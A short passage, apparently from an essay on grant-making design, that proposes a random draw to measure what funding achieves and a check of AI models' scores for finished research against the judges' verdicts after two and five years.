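The random draw would also let the judges measure what difference the money made, which Optimism never managed to do. Eighty applicants from the first three groups would get no grant purely by chance, and the judges could check what they achieved without one.

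The funder could also have the AI models score the finished work after two years, again without seeing the judges' verdicts. If those scores matched the verdicts much better than the models' earlier scores for the proposals did, that would be good evidence for using AI in retroactive rounds. Two years is too short to judge research on AI systems that don't exist yet, so the funder should set aside money to repeat the review after five years.
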